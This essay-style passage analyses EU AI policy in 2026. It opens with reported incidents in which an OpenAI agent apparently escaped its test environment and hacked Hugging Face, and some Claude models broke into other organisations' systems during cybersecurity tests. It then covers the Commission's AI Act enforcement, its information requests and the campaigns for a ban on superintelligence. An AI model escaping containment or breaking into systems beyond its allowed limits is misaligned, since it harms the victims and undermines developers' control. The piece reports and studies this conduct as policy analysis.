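In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Days later Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. These were small cases of AI acting outside the limits its developers had set. The experts who signed the warnings of 2023 had described such loss of control mostly as something that might happen.

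The incidents are hard to place on either side of the division between present harms and extinction risk. The break-ins at four organisations were an ordinary kind of damage, but people who fear extinction had long expected advanced AI to escape its developers' control, and could see the break-ins as an early, minor form of this. Officials worried only about cybersecurity and campaigners worried about human survival therefore both had reason to want an investigation.

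The AI agent hacks also come closer than ChatGPT's launch to Birkland's narrow definition of a focusing event. They were sudden and rare, harmed particular victims, and suggested that worse could follow. They do not meet his condition that policymakers and the public learn of the event at the same time. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) quotes a Commission official who said that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. Two days before the EU gained the power to enforce monitoring by developers, another official said the incidents highlighted its importance.

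### The Commission's new powers

The duties on general-purpose AI had applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says the rules cover risks that have "recently drawn public attention", such as AI acting outside human control and threats to European cybersecurity. Lawmakers had set the enforcement date in 2024, so Mythos and the break-ins did not cause enforcement to begin, but they did influence how the Commission explained it and probably what it did first.

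The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3% of yearly turnover. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that a developer can be fined just for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation. Implementing rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, require the Commission to specify the technical means a developer must use to give it access, and let independent experts carry out evaluations on its behalf.

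The staff for this work is small. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's roughly 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to an answer from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, reported by Agence Europe. In April, some of the office's own officials thought it had too few staff to handle a major crisis.

A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the first executive director of a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, and Bengio is a member. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 on incidents of loss of control and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. In 2019 the Commission's earlier expert group mentioned self-improving AI only in a footnote. The two groups have different members, and the panel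 exists partly to look for such dangers, but this is still a large change in what a Commission advisory body treats as part of its normal work.

In the first known use of the new powers, the Commission sent information requests to selected developers of the most advanced models. Nemko's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices* reports that the Commission did not name the recipients, and that it left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them. Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents. The office reportedly found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

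Digital Watch's *Dublin International AI Summit to spotlight Europe’s AI ambitions* describes the Dublin event as a summit on using AI to "revolutionise Europe's competitiveness". Virkkunen evidently saw no contradiction between that theme and the enforcement. Fortune (2026) placed the new enforcement team within the EU's strategy of "tech sovereignty", alongside fines on large technology companies and investment in AI infrastructure. Wanting Europe to depend less on American companies would give the Commission a reason to supervise them strictly even if it had little fear of their models.

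*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had opened no formal investigation by 6 December.

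An investigation might fail because the break-ins happened during testing, and the AI Act exempts research. The Commission could argue that the developers had failed to assess the risks of their internal work, but some lawyers doubt that the Act extends that far. President Trump has also put pressure on the Commission by threatening the EU with substantial tariffs after it fined Google in July under a different law. Dropping the cases would therefore be poor evidence that Commission officials had lost interest in the danger.

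### Campaigns against superintelligence

Campaigners had meanwhile moved from asking for a pause to asking for a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by people from outside computer science, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Prince Harry.

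In Britain the group ControlAI lobbied members of parliament one by one. By December 2025 more than 100 members of the Commons and the Lords had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. In 2023 the prime minister had been the most prominent British politician to speak about extinction. Concern about extreme risks had apparently moved from the head of government to backbenchers and members of the House of Lords, who can speak more freely but have less power over policy.

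The campaigns show that organised concern about extinction outlasted 2023 and gained new supporters, but they do not explain what the EU did in 2026. The officials who questioned Anthropic and OpenAI asked about software flaws, test environments and access to models, and none proposed banning superintelligence. The campaigners' influence is easier to see in the general-purpose chapter and its code of practice, which gave the officials grounds for their questions.

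### A different kind of attention

The renewed attention of 2026 came from different people than in 2023, when millions of Europeans had a new product to try and newspapers wrote about it for months. The clearest reactions in 2026 came from institutions. There is much less evidence about the European public, and it does not suggest a second wave of alarm. Continental Europeans remained fairly calm in the surveys, while Britons worried mostly about jobs and the economy.

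The reasons for attention had also changed. In 2023 Sunak and von der Leyen relied on the authority of scientists who warned of a danger nobody had yet seen. In October 2026 the Commission asked about break-ins that the companies had admitted. The law also required the AI Office to examine advanced models in 2026, regardless of press coverage, whereas no EU body had a similar job in March 2023.

This most closely matches Downs's fifth stage, in which the institutions created in response to public alarm remain after it fades, and interest sometimes revives. But Downs expected the problem to matter less to people by then, and by several measures AI mattered more. Parliaments discussed it more often than in 2023, and the EU was using powers it did not have then. His cycle better describes the treatment of high-risk uses. In 2023, MEPs promised to protect people from biased software, but companies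 and governments objected to the cost. In 2026, after an election, the European Parliament postponed the rules until the end of 2027, with few votes against.

Even so, the revival depended on a few companies. Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, and Anthropic and OpenAI themselves disclosed the break-ins. Developers of the most capable models must now report serious incidents to the AI Office, but they do not have to tell the public. Officials could therefore learn more about AI's dangers while newspapers and voters hear of them only when a company or the Commission decides to publish.
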